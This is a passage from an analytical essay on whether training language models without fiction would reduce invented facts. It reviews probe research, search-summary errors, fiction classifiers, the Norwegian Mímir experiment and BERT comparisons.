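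*Contrastive Projection* (2026) gives a small example of a model filling a gap in its knowledge with no obvious influence from stories. The researchers gave Phi-2, a small language model, sentences that break off just before a mountain's height. It continued with 3,724 metres for the real Mount Cook and about 2,800 metres for the invented Mount Silverhorn. The model was almost as sure of the first token of the invented height. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 2.36 for Silverhorn and 2.14 for Mount Cook. The difference was in the model's internal activity. For real mountains, the researchers could read off related words such as "volcano" and "climbers", but for Silverhorn they found only round numbers in the range typical of mountains. This is one example from one small model, but the invented height seems to come from the typical range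 of mountain heights, which the model could have learned from any atlas.

Training only on nonfiction would therefore probably not prevent most gap-filling. Stories may influence which name a model gives, or how likely it is to give one. To find out, researchers would have to compare the experts invented by a model trained only on nonfiction with those invented by one trained on both fiction and nonfiction.

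### Stories found by search

In 2026, Google's AI Overviews presented entries from the SCP Foundation's fiction site as fact, and Futurism found at least 20 examples. One described SCP-426, a haunted toaster whose victims come to believe they are toasters. It was written in the first person, as if by the toaster, and listed the victims' injuries as real events. Another described SCP-565, a severed head that crawls along the seabed like a crab, and referred readers to official records. The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) notes that the SCP site states plainly that its contents are invented.

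The errors varied. According to WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026), some summaries included words like "lore" or "SCP universe", and later tests could not reproduce some of the results. Google's AI Mode, a separate chat-like interface, correctly labelled the severed head as fictional. An ordinary list of search results shows the site's name and neighbouring links, which would alert most people to the fiction, so a summary that leaves those out needs an explicit label.

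Fan wikis cause the same problem. In December 2024 the programmer Simon Willison found an AI Overview that described *Encanto 2*, a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film, and listed directors and a composer for it. The summary drew on a page from Idea Wiki, where fans write up films they would like to see.

Changing the training corpus cannot keep such pages out, because the model reads them only after the user asks a question. The operator of the search feature could exclude known fiction sites or give the model the site's own description along with the text. Removing fiction from training might make these errors more common. A model that has read thousands of SCP entries and discussions of them may recognize a new one as fiction, but a numbered report on a dangerous object would look like the other reports in the training data to a model that has seen only nonfiction. Nobody appears to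 have tested this, but it follows from the way a model infers what kind of text it is reading.

### What the models represent internally

A model's answers alone don't show whether it failed to distinguish fact from fiction or distinguished them but didn't use the distinction. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal representations of sixteen open models, using affirmative and negated short statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

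The true, false and wholly made-up statements came from an earlier dataset that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built for *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). One true statement is "The city of Surat is located in India", and one made-up statement is "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They used a program to generate the made-up names from common letter sequences, then removed any that database checks and web searches showed to be real. Dies and colleagues added statements from known fiction. They took cities from books, films, comics and games, medicines from sources such as a fan encyclopedia and a list of fictional drugs, and words from Roald Dahl's stories and the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi. Two examples are that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean and that a snozzberry is a type of berry.

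Dies and colleagues measured how far the internal activity for each kind of statement lay from the activity for true statements, on a scale where false statements scored between 0.14 and 0.40. They also trained a probe of that activity to separate true statements from everything else, then relabelled the fictional statements as true and trained it again. If a model represents fiction as something quite distinct, the retrained probe can classify the fictional statements as true without changing how it classifies the statements that really are true. They repeated this with the made-up statements, and with random noise as a control, and counted the classifications that changed.

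| Subject | Distance from true: fictional | Distance from true: made-up | Changed verdicts: fictional | Changed verdicts: made-up | Changed verdicts: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.28 | 0.58 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Medicines | 1.30 | 0.44 | 1.3% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 1.41 | 0.33 | 8.2% | 40.6% | 7.3% |

Familiar fiction disturbed the boundary much less than unfamiliar inventions did. (The paper's own counts give 9.0% for word definitions, not 8.2%, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) In the models' internal activity, Bikini Bottom lies far from the real cities, while the invented city of Norminsk lies close to them. The disturbances were smaller in an extended analysis of 21 models. In almost every case, the probe went on to reject fewer than a tenth of the true statements it had accepted, and made-up statements were more disruptive than fictional ones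 mainly for medicines and definitions. The analysis also tested the models' answers after telling them in the prompt to believe certain statements. Made-up statements again often led models to reject more truths than fictional ones did.

One objection is that the probe might pick up on spelling, since fictional words such as Dothraki ones have different letter patterns from English words. The extended analysis partly answers this by testing more made-up names that imitate the fictional ones' spelling. These often disrupted the probe as much as the other made-up names did, which suggests that familiarity matters more than spelling. The results are still limited because only the probe's verdicts changed. The models' internal activity stayed the same throughout, so the percentages are not rates of false answers.

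This is some evidence against the proposal. The models already keep famous fiction well apart from fact, but they handle plausible names that are missing from their training data badly. Removing fiction would make Gotham City one of those names. Fan fiction also contains thousands of minor characters who each appear in a single story. A model may handle them more like Norminsk than like Gotham City, but the study includes no statements about such characters.

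A model can separate fiction from fact and still represent what is true within a story. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of statement, using about 1,200 of each kind, half true and half false. One kind concerned the real world, such as the boiling point of water, and another concerned fictional worlds, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on either kind also worked well on the other. Ying and colleagues also found internal patterns that distinguish true from false in only one kind of statement, so the two notions of truth overlap but aren't identical. These results are consistent with the distances in the table, because statements about Middle-earth can lie far from statements about Europe even if true statements differ from false ones in much the same way in both groups.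 But they also mean that a developer can't rely on a truth probe to catch fiction, since the probe may well classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true.

A model trained to predict text may learn to represent truth because doing so improves its predictions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a very small model. In their training data, true statements tended to appear beside other true ones and false beside false, so distinguishing the two kinds of passage helped the model predict the next statement. If large models learn the distinction in the same way, they need some false statements in their training data. A model trained only on nonfiction would still see some, because real nonfiction contains plenty of errors and lies, but it would lose many of the clearest examples.

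Further training can also weaken a model's distinction between fact and fiction. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* 3%. The researchers then trained it on invented reports, company messages and news articles describing the supposed habits of an AI system. None of these concerned Harry Potter, yet the model then gave him a 55% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation 53%. Averaged over four such sets of documents, the gap in this probability between real things and known fiction shrank from 84.8 to 38.6 percentage points.

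In a probe of the same model's internal activity, the average probability that real things were real fell from 76% to 60%, while the figure for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. The text that caused this presented inventions as fact, and novels may not have the same effect. Timing also mattered. Nutter and colleagues had trained the finished assistant directly. When they instead trained the version from before post-training and added the resulting changes to the assistant, the estimated chance that Harry Potter was real was 25%. Inventions may therefore do less harm in pretraining, which includes most of the fiction a model is trained on, than in late finetuning.

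## Sorting a corpus into fiction and nonfiction

A developer who wants to remove fiction, or train a separate model on it, has to find it first. Fan fiction archives are the easiest place to start, because each is on a single web domain and its writers label what they post.

### Blocking an archive

In late October 2026, Archive of Our Own (AO3) had 12 million users and 18.8 million works across more than 83,250 fandoms (communities of fans around a particular book, band or show). AO3 (2025) had announced passing 16 million works a year earlier. Each story carries tags for its fandom, characters and age rating, so nobody needs a classifier to identify these pages.

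The Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs the site, says in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that it limits how fast visitors can request pages, watches for abusive traffic and has asked Common Crawl not to copy the site. It doesn't try to block every automated visitor, because that would also shut out search engines, researchers and fans making backups. Common Crawl says its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website lists pages that crawlers should avoid. It also says the crawler never logs in, so authors can keep a story from it by restricting the story to registered users. But *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a report on bots that visit online heritage collections, found that AI scraping bots largely ignore robots.txt.

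The request to Common Crawl also came late. Fanlore's *AO3 & AI Generated Content*, an article on a fan-run wiki, dates it to 23 December 2022. *Essential-Web v1.0* draws on 101 Common Crawl snapshots, 89 of which predate the request. A developer who wants the archive out of a corpus therefore has to filter the older snapshots too.

Blocking the archive's own address would miss any copies that people post elsewhere. In April 2025 news broke that a user called nyuuzyou had copied the archive wholesale and posted the dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, by nyuuzyou, describes it as about 12.6 million publicly available works with their full text and tags. Hugging Face disabled access after a takedown notice. According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, nyuuzyou then uploaded the data to a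 Chinese platform, which removed it within hours, and to a personal website in Russia, where it stayed up. *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, by another Hugging Face user, yrtsk, contains only tags and identifiers for about 13 million works, without the story text, but includes directions for fetching the rest.

It would also miss other archives. Anime News Network (2024) found text from Shōsetsuka ni Narō, a Japanese site for amateur novels, in at least five of the 21 segments of a 65-gigabyte dataset. Publishers often release stories from that site as books, so the same text can enter a corpus again as an ebook, as *Fifty Shades of Grey* did.

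A corpus also contains writing about fiction, such as fan wikis, reviews, forum threads and plot summaries. Wettig and colleagues classified 8.1% of their web tokens as entertainment and 3.0% as games. These topics include celebrities, music and gambling, but if a fifth of that text described invented people and events, it would make up 2.2% of the corpus, more than all the creative writing the researchers found. It isn't clear that a developer should want to remove it. A review of the romance about the frigate captain is true as a description of the book, and a model can learn from it that the captain is a character, whereas a fan wiki's article on the captain may never mention that.

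### How a classifier recognizes fiction

Outside the archives, a developer needs a classifier, a program that turns a document into numbers, compares them with the numbers for documents already known to be fiction or nonfiction, and outputs a probability that the document is fiction. The developer then picks a threshold, such as 50%, and treats every document above it as fiction.

In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, Piper and Zhou (2024) represented each document with only 40 numbers. Each number is the frequency of a "supersense", a broad class of nouns or verbs. For example, "eyes" and "hand" count as body nouns, and "door" and "room" as artefact nouns. For each comparison, they trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on four fifths of the documents and tested it on the rest. They did this five times so that every document was in the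 test set once.

They report a score called F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the documents labelled fiction that really are fiction, with recall (R), the share of the fiction that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. But F1 also depends on how much of the sample is fiction, and several of these samples contain far more fiction than nonfiction. The last column below therefore gives the F1 for calling every document fiction, assuming that F1 measures how well the classifier finds fiction.

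| Fiction | Nonfiction | F1 | F1 if everything is "fiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,948 AO3 stories | 627 books since 2001 | 0.996 | 0.97 |
| 9,948 AO3 stories | 2,643 true stories from Reddit | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| 1,934 books since 2001 | 627 books since 2001 | 0.973 | 0.86 |
| 1,025 of these, in the first person | 229 memoirs | 0.964 | 0.90 |
| 900 of these, in the third person | 193 biographies | 0.987 | 0.90 |
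| 243 books from India, Nigeria and South Africa | 627 books since 2001 | 0.893 | 0.44 |
| 2,500 pages from historical books | 2,500 pages from historical books | 0.886 | 0.67 |

Fan fiction is easy to recognize even beside other amateur writing from the web. But Piper and Zhou used stories of 2,000 to 10,000 words from the 15 most popular fandoms, so the result may not hold for very short pieces or for fan fiction written as fake documents. The lower score for books from India, Nigeria and South Africa seems to come from the small sample. A sample of 243 American bestsellers or reviewed books would have the same problem, and a similarly small set of other modern fiction scored 0.901.

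The most useful clues are words for parts of the body, seeing, hearing, and touching, which are more common in fiction. Words for groups of people are more typical of nonfiction. The difference in physical words makes sense because a novelist can describe what a character saw and felt in any scene, while a historian rarely has a source for such details.

A memoirist does have one, which makes memoirs harder. An F1 of 0.964 corresponds to roughly 75 errors among the 1,254 books in that comparison. The score doesn't show how many of those were memoirs, but if all were, the classifier would have labelled a third of the memoirs as fiction.

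Piper and Zhou also trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another. A classifier trained on nineteenth-century pages scored 0.903 on later ones, so the clues have changed little over time. A classifier trained on modern books recognized 67.5% of 100 ordinary short stories by GPT-4 as fiction. It recognized none of another 100 that GPT-4 was asked to write with many historical dates, invented social groups instead of individual characters, and no descriptions of bodies. A classifier trained on folk tales and modern nonfiction recognized all the ordinary stories and 99.5% of the second set.

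Those disguised stories are the study's closest match to in-universe text, and they suggest that a filter trained on novels could miss much of it. The folk-tale result suggests that the right training examples can fix this, at least for GPT-4's stories. But someone would first have to collect those examples, and people keep inventing new formats for fiction.

### Labelling trillions of tokens

Classifiers for the whole web mostly learn from labels produced by larger models. Wettig and colleagues trained one with 140 million parameters on a million pages labeled by a small Llama model and 80,000 labeled by a very large one. The classifier chose the same format as the large model on 91.8% of test pages, and on 80.5% for the worst of the 24 formats. Both figures cover only the 79% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, which probably excludes many of the pages that are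 hard to place as fiction or nonfiction. The large model's labels are also imperfect, since changing the order of the options and examples in its instructions changed about 3% of even its confident format labels.

*Essential-Web v1.0* labels each document under two schemes for its type. One has a category for literary and creative text, and the other copies the formats of Wettig and colleagues. The developers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts matches that would happen by chance:

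κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Their classifier's agreement scores on the two schemes were 0.83 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It was compared with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not with people, and because a document could have two labels, sharing either one counted as agreement. The scores are good, but they cover every type of page together. The random test set had 2,017 documents. If fiction is as common there as in other web text, only a few dozen of them are fiction, which is too few to measure the error rate on fiction precisely.

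Cost is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. Labelling all 23.6 billion documents took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or 512 chips for a week. At an illustrative price of two dollars an hour, that comes to $180,000. The larger model that supplied the training labels is about 50 times slower and would have needed roughly 4.5 million GPU-hours. Since the labels are public, a developer who uses this corpus can filter out literary text almost for free.

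The same corpus has a label for technical correctness, which may seem more relevant to a factual model than genre, but even capable models fairly often give different answers about whether a page is correct. The classifier's kappa on this label is only 0.72, and the larger model it learned from scored 0.52.

### What a 98% accurate classifier throws away

Suppose 4% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is fiction, and a classifier correctly labels 98% of both the fiction and the nonfiction. A Norwegian project reported about this accuracy for its fiction classifier. The classifier would divide the corpus as follows, in billions of tokens.

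| | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction (400) | 8 | 392 |
| Nonfiction (9,600) | 9,408 | 192 |

The filter works well by one measure, because fiction falls from 4% of the corpus to less than 0.1%. But a third of the discarded text is nonfiction. There is so much more nonfiction to begin with that a 2% error rate on it produces a large pile. In general, if fiction's share of the corpus is p and the error rate is e, the nonfiction share of the discarded pile is

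e(1 − p) / [e(1 − p) + p(1 − e)].

If fiction makes up only 1.9% of the corpus, the share of creative writing in the sample of Common Crawl, 51% of what the developer throws away would be nonfiction.

A classifier makes its mistakes on text that resembles fiction, so losing 192 billion tokens of nonfiction would matter more than losing a random 2%, which would have little effect. Wettig and colleagues put 6.6% of web tokens in a category for essays, obituaries, memoirs and similar professional writing, which would be 660 billion tokens here. If all the errors fell in that category, the corpus would lose 29% of it.

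The 8 billion tokens of fiction that stay in equal 80,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. An unusually large share of that text would look factual, and a small number of documents can be enough to implant a false belief in a model.

Error rates on real web text could be lower than this. Product pages make up 11.5% of the sample of Common Crawl, and no reasonable classifier would confuse them with novels. Piper and Zhou compared fiction mostly with memoirs, biographies and other narrative books, which is a much harder test. A developer can also set a stricter threshold, at which a classifier might find only 90% of the fiction but mislabel just 0.5% of the nonfiction. In the example, 40 billion tokens of fiction would then stay in and 48 billion tokens of nonfiction would be removed. Which setting is better depends on whether the leftover fiction does more harm than the lost nonfiction would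 have done good, and published error rates don't measure either effect.

### Cases that fit neither pile

A better classifier wouldn't remove every difficulty, because for some texts people disagree about the right answer or would want to split the document.

Historical novels mix invention with fact on the same page. A novel about Waterloo may have the date, the weather and the generals right but include an invented lieutenant. A filter that labels whole documents must either keep the invented details or discard the accurate ones with them. A filter could instead label each passage, but short passages contain few clues. A version of BERT that Piper and Zhou trained on extracts from modern books reached an F1 of 0.80 on single sentences and 0.90 on five-sentence passages. The five-sentence classifier mislabelled about 11% of the nonfiction as fiction. At that rate, a passage filter on the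 10-trillion-token corpus would discard nearly 1.1 trillion tokens of nonfiction to remove 364 billion of fiction. It also wouldn't separate the true sentences in a novel from the false ones, because it classifies passages only by whether they read like a novel.

Reviews and literary criticism have the reverse problem, because they are nonfiction that quotes fiction. Wettig and colleagues tell the labelling model to choose the most prominent format, so a review with a long extract could be labelled as either fiction or nonfiction. The second label in *Essential-Web v1.0* helps a little, since a developer could set aside pages with both a literary label and another one.

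Textbooks contain many invented people and situations. Medical students read about a 54-year-old man with chest pain, law students about a client who signed the wrong contract, and children about someone buying melons. Philosophers imagine a runaway trolley, and physicists imagine riding alongside a beam of light. These examples are technically fiction, but removing them would damage the text that a factual model should learn from. A document filter would keep most of them because the surrounding text reads as a textbook, but it might be more likely to remove a collection of case studies or word problems.

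Satire and in-universe text are entirely invented, but neither labelling scheme has a category for them. Wettig and colleagues define a knowledge article partly by its objective and neutral style, which a good fan wiki also has. Under their definition, the article should also come from a moderated platform or a reputable source, but a model given only a page's text and address can't always determine whether it does. Their topic labels can't isolate satire either, because they group humour with film news and celebrity gossip under entertainment.

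A company that filed the Quran or the Book of Genesis under either fiction or nonfiction would be taking a theological position, and a more accurate classifier wouldn't change that. In Piper and Zhou's tests, folk tales were almost perfectly distinguishable from nineteenth-century nonfiction, with an F1 of 0.991, so a classifier could easily learn to discard creation stories too. Religion is the topic of 4.8% of the web tokens in Wettig and colleagues' sample. A developer that labels text instead of sorting it into two piles could avoid choosing between fiction and nonfiction by giving myth and scripture a separate label.

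### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle argued in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) that what the writer is doing makes a text fiction, not any property of its grammar or meaning. The same words could therefore be fiction or nonfiction. Searle compares a newspaper report with a passage from an Iris Murdoch novel. The reporter makes assertions, and so is committed to their truth and should be able to give evidence for them. Murdoch only pretends to make assertions, without meaning to deceive anyone.

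Piper and Zhou's results are compatible with Searle's view, though they present them as evidence against this kind of view. Searle's claim is about what makes a text fiction, while a filter needs only features that usually accompany fiction. In a hospital, a uniform is a good guide to who the nurses are, even though it isn't what makes them nurses. Counting words like "eyes" and "hands" works so well because most novelists want readers to recognize a novel and write accordingly.

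The objection matters when a writer adopts the style of fact, as in an SCP entry or a spoof news report. The disguised GPT-4 stories show how badly a filter can then fail. Searle's argument also suggests using evidence from outside the text, such as a library catalogue, a publisher's notice or an archive's tags, to establish whether the author was writing fiction. Web addresses help too. When Wettig and colleagues withheld the address from their format classifier, its accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.9%, about twice the drop for their topic classifier. A sensible filter would therefore combine a classifier with lists of known fiction sites.

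Even a filter that sorted texts perfectly by their authors' intentions would keep hoaxes and fabricated memoirs. By Searle's account these aren't fiction, because their authors mean readers to believe them. In 2006 reporters revealed that James Frey had made up parts of his memoir *A Million Little Pieces*. Those parts were false assertions rather than the pretended assertions of fiction. Searle also allows that novelists sometimes make sincere assertions within their novels, and gives the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* as an example. The filter would also discard *War and Peace*, even though it describes real battles and generals.

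## Experiments that add fiction or leave it out

The obvious test of the proposal is to train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without its fiction, then count the invented facts in both models' answers. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. The closest one comes from Norway, where the government wanted to know whether authors should be paid for training data.

### The Mímir project

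In November 2023, organizations representing Norwegian authors and publishers demanded compensation for the use of their works in training language models. The government asked the National Library to measure how much training on copyrighted text improves a model. The library and two universities had six months to assemble the text, train 17 models and test them. *The Mímir Project* (National Library of Norway, 2024) describes the method. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2025) gives the detailed scores.

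The library has digitized almost every book in Norwegian, so the researchers could train a model on billions of words of fiction separately from everything else, which few developers can do. Where the catalogue didn't give a book's genre, they used a classifier to identify it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on 40 billion words of web pages, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code, older books and some newspapers. They then trained nine copies of that model further, each on a different set of copyrighted text. One copy got 5.3 billion words of fiction from about 117,000 books, and another got 12.4 billion words of nonfiction from about 360,000 books. The other sets included newspapers, translated books and all the books together.

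Every copy was trained for 10,000 steps beyond the original 64,000, so about the last 14% of its training used only its own set. The sets differed in size, so the smaller ones were repeated more often. The library reports that the training program went through the fiction more than five times but the newspapers only about twice.

The web pages used to train the base model must have included some stories, and the 2.3 billion words of out-of-copyright books surely included novels, so it was not a factual model in the proposal's sense. The experiment compares this mixed model with the same model after long further training on fiction alone. It therefore tests the effect of adding fiction, and removing fiction could have a different effect.

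The researchers gave every model 28 tasks, grouped them into nine skills and scored each skill from 0 to 100. The overall score is the sum of the nine, so the maximum is 900.

| Further training on | Overall | Fairness and truthfulness | World knowledge | Common sense | Variation and readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 413.98 | 53.51 | 41.10 | 39.85 | 59.66 |
| Fiction books | 408.20 | 47.99 | 39.74 | 41.39 | 64.33 |
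| Nonfiction books | 427.40 | 56.51 | 41.06 | 40.66 | 60.14 |
| All books | 427.30 | 55.15 | 41.54 | 39.59 | 61.24 |
| Newspapers | 440.35 | 48.04 | 41.55 | 37.79 | 60.85 |

De la Rosa and colleagues conclude that adding fiction "seems to be detrimental". They describe it as the only addition that lowered the overall score, but their detailed results show that translated books also lowered it, to 409.54.

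### What the overall score is made of

The overall score doesn't reliably show how factual a model is. Nonfiction beat fiction by 19.2 points, but 11.3 of those came from a single skill, Norwegian language, which covers commas, grammatical corrections and idioms. The fiction copy did worst of the nine copies on that skill and best on variation. The National Library of Norway calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Nobel laureate, who uses few full stops. The newspapers' lead has a similar explanation. They raised the overall score by 26.4 points, but Norwegian language and translation together rose by 31.2, so the other seven skills combined got slightly worse.

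The researchers measured world knowledge, which is more relevant here, with two sets of questions, one of them based on quizzes from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. Fiction lowered the score by 1.4 points, the direction supporters of the proposal would expect. But 12.4 billion words of nonfiction books left it almost unchanged (41.06 against 41.10). The score was much higher, 53.27, when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, and trained it on the same 40 billion words. The amount of earlier training seems to have mattered far more here than the genre of the last few billion words.

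Fiction raised the common-sense score by 1.5 points and translated books raised it by 3.5, while newspapers lowered it by 2.1. The gain from fiction is weak evidence that novels teach models about everyday life. Fiction and nonfiction each raised the score, but the copy trained on all books, which combines the two, scored lower than either of those copies and slightly lower than the base model. Differences of a point or two in this table may well be noise.

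The gain in variation and readability, 4.7 points, is larger and more believable. The score combines a measure of repetitiveness with average sentence length and the proportion of long words, so the gain doesn't reflect variety alone. Novels have plenty of dialogue in short sentences and plain words, and a model that learns to write this way would score somewhat better on readability even if its vocabulary stayed the same.

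The experiment also lacks a control copy trained for 10,000 more steps on the original corpus, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues had in their study of invented events. All nine copies scored lower than the base model on reading comprehension and summarization, and the copy trained on nonfiction books had the lowest reading comprehension score, 31.84 against the base model's 38.04. Apparently, a model loses some of its earlier skills when it trains for long on any single kind of text. Without the control, that loss can't be separated from the effect of fiction. The fairest comparison is therefore between the fiction and nonfiction copies, which at least went through the same procedure on the same type of hardware.

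### Does fiction make a model less truthful?

On fairness and truthfulness, the fiction copy scored 8.5 points below the nonfiction copy and 5.5 below the base model. This result doesn't hold up very well under scrutiny, though at face value it is the strongest experimental support for the proposal.

The newspapers lowered the score by almost exactly as much as the novels did, to 48.04. Newspapers contain errors, but nobody would call them fiction, and excluding them from a factual model would be absurd. If the falsehood of novels caused the first drop, something else must have caused the second, and that something else might account for both. (Translated books brought the score down to 48.21, but presumably many of them are novels, so they don't count as separate evidence.)

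The result for the copy trained on all books also fits poorly with the idea that fiction is harmful. About 30% of the words in that set were fiction, yet the copy scored 55.15, keeping more than half of the gain from nonfiction. If fiction did harm in proportion to its share, the copy should have scored about 54.0. So including novels alongside nonfiction lowered the score no more than their share would predict, and possibly less. By the same proportional reasoning, removing creative writing from a web corpus where it makes up 1.9% of the text would raise the score by only about 0.16 points.

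The score covers three tests, according to NbAiLab's *mimir-evaluation-suite*, the project's code repository. One tests for social bias by having the model rank sentences and counting the more probable one as its choice. The other two use NorTruthfulQA, a set of Norwegian questions about common misconceptions, one with multiple-choice answers and one with free answers. Training on romance novels full of stereotyped men and women could easily change a model's results on the bias test without changing its answers about history or medicine. If the three tests count equally, a 17-point fall on the bias test alone would be enough to produce the whole 5.5-point drop.

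Separate scores for the three tests would settle this, but the paper reports only the combined figure. It refers readers to the repository for the rest, but the repository's front page lists the tests without results.

Even a clear fall on NorTruthfulQA would be weak evidence about confabulation, because the test has no questions about missing birthdays or fictional frigate captains. A question about a misconception might be whether bats are blind or whether people use only a tenth of their brains. A model gets it wrong by repeating a common belief, and many people write such things in nonfiction. Novels could plausibly make this worse, since characters believe myths too.

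The score also jumps around for reasons that have nothing to do with fiction:

| Change to the training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model trained further on fiction | 53.51 | 47.99 |
| All the copyrighted text included from the start | 53.51 | 51.01 |
| The same, but starting from Mistral 7B | 51.28 | 54.64 |
| Mistral 7B itself trained on the base corpus | 64.93 | 51.28 |
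| 5,000 example instructions, model trained from scratch | 51.01 | 46.10 |
| 5,000 example instructions, model started from Mistral 7B | 54.64 | 57.80 |

Adding the same copyrighted text lowered the score in one pair of models and raised it in another. Finetuning on the same instructions also lowered the score in one pair and raised it in another. The largest drop, 13.7 points, came from training an English model on the Norwegian base corpus. Some random variation is unavoidable with tests of this size. The multiple-choice version of NorTruthfulQA has 545 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of at least two points, and the researchers trained each model only once. They also reported each model's score with the prompt and number of worked examples that gave the best result, so the scores partly reflect luck.

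Repeating the small sets may have exaggerated any real effect. The National Library of Norway acknowledges that repetition amplifies these sets' effects, and that the trends might have been different if the researchers had cut down the large sets instead. Placing the fiction at the very end of training may also have exaggerated the effect, since invented text seems to disturb a model more when it comes late in training.

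The library also describes a design that would have suited this question better, in which the researchers would have removed one set at a time from the full 82-billion-word corpus and trained a new model from scratch on what was left. They estimate that comparing the two strategies would have taken about five times the computing power. They also did not release the models trained on copyrighted text, so outsiders can't test the factual knowledge of the copy trained on fiction.

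De la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language, and they call for new tests that cover them. They also call for separate experiments on fantasy and historical fiction, which the Mímir fiction set combines. The distinction matters for invented facts because a historical novel contradicts the record on specific points that a user might ask about, while a fantasy novel mostly describes places that no factual question mentions.

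### Wikipedia with and without novels

A smaller experiment comes closer to comparing a factual model with a mixed one. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT from scratch on 2 billion words each. They trained one only on English Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, which they had collected from Smashwords in 2021 to recreate BookCorpus.

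Roland and So tested the two models on passages that neither had trained on. They hid the words one at a time and counted how often each model's top guess was right.

| Training text | Accuracy on Wikipedia | Accuracy on novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 65% | 54% |
| Three quarters Wikipedia, one quarter novels | 63% | 66% |

Adding the novels to the training data lowered accuracy on Wikipedia by two percentage points and raised it on novels by twelve. The mixed model's loss was about 0.23 bits per hidden word higher on Wikipedia and 1.03 bits lower on novels.

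The two-point drop in accuracy may have little to do with fiction itself. Both models trained on the same total amount of text, so the mixed model had a quarter less Wikipedia. It would probably have lost some accuracy even if Roland and So had removed those 500 million words without replacing them. They could have measured that loss by training a third model on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia alone, but they compared only two. The comparison is still useful because a developer who swaps fiction for more nonfiction makes this kind of trade, but it can't show that novels interfere with learning facts.

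The differences on individual words are more revealing than the averages. Even on Wikipedia text, the mixed model was consistently better at predicting a couple of dozen words. Many were pronouns, such as "you", "she", "him" and "them". Others were "know", "want", "eyes", "could", "would", "something" and "nothing". Roland and So argue that a pronoun refers to someone the text has already introduced, so a model has to keep track of who is who to predict it, and novels give a lot of practice at that. This skill is also useful for nonfiction, such as a biography that mentions two sisters and their mother in one paragraph.

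The mixed model fell furthest behind the other model on a set of words that included the first names "Michelle" and "Ronnie". This could be a small sign of lost factual knowledge, because a first name hidden in an encyclopedia article usually belongs to a real person, and guessing it may require knowing who the article is about. The gap could equally come from the missing quarter of Wikipedia, or from novels, where the name Michelle could belong to anyone.

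Roland and So also had each model write fifty sentences by repeatedly replacing randomly chosen words until a new sentence emerged. The model trained only on Wikipedia wrote like an encyclopedia, but at least some of what it wrote was false. One sentence described parliamentary elections in British India in October and November 1902 and gave them the name Lok Sabha, which is the lower house of independent India and held its first elections half a century later. Another gave an unnamed band a debut single that reached number 22 on the American chart in 1995. A third described a female of an unnamed species that builds a dummy nest for 28 to 31 eggs.

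If the calibration argument is right, even a model that has never seen a novel should produce sentences like these. The mixed model's sentences were mostly dialogue, private thoughts and physical action, such as a man putting an arm around a woman while flying a plane. Few readers would mistake such sentences for statements of fact, so in this small sample the factual model's inventions were more misleading.

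The same sample could also suggest that fiction has a disproportionate influence on what a model writes. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue and another quarter described what characters thought or did, so roughly three quarters read like fiction, although novels made up only a quarter of its training text. But Roland and So gave the model no question or context to indicate which kind of text they wanted, and they note that their sampling method favours common words, which probably made the pronouns and plain verbs of novels more likely to appear. When given a real encyclopedia passage, the mixed model filled in 63% of the words correctly. The sample therefore doesn't show that the model would slip into fiction halfway through a factual answer.

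BERT is also very small and old by current standards. A much larger model might learn from novels without doing any worse on facts from Wikipedia, or it might retain more of the novels' false statements.

### Training on one kind of text

The web contains many kinds of nonfiction, and the effect of removing fiction would depend on which kinds remained. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models for 100 billion tokens each, every model on one type of web text. A classifier had sorted the text by register, which roughly means its genre and purpose. They tested the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks covering school science, academic subjects, common sense, and physical and social situations.

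| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text that is both instructions and information | 46.5% |
| Random sample of all types | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7% |
| Instructions and recipes | 44.7% |
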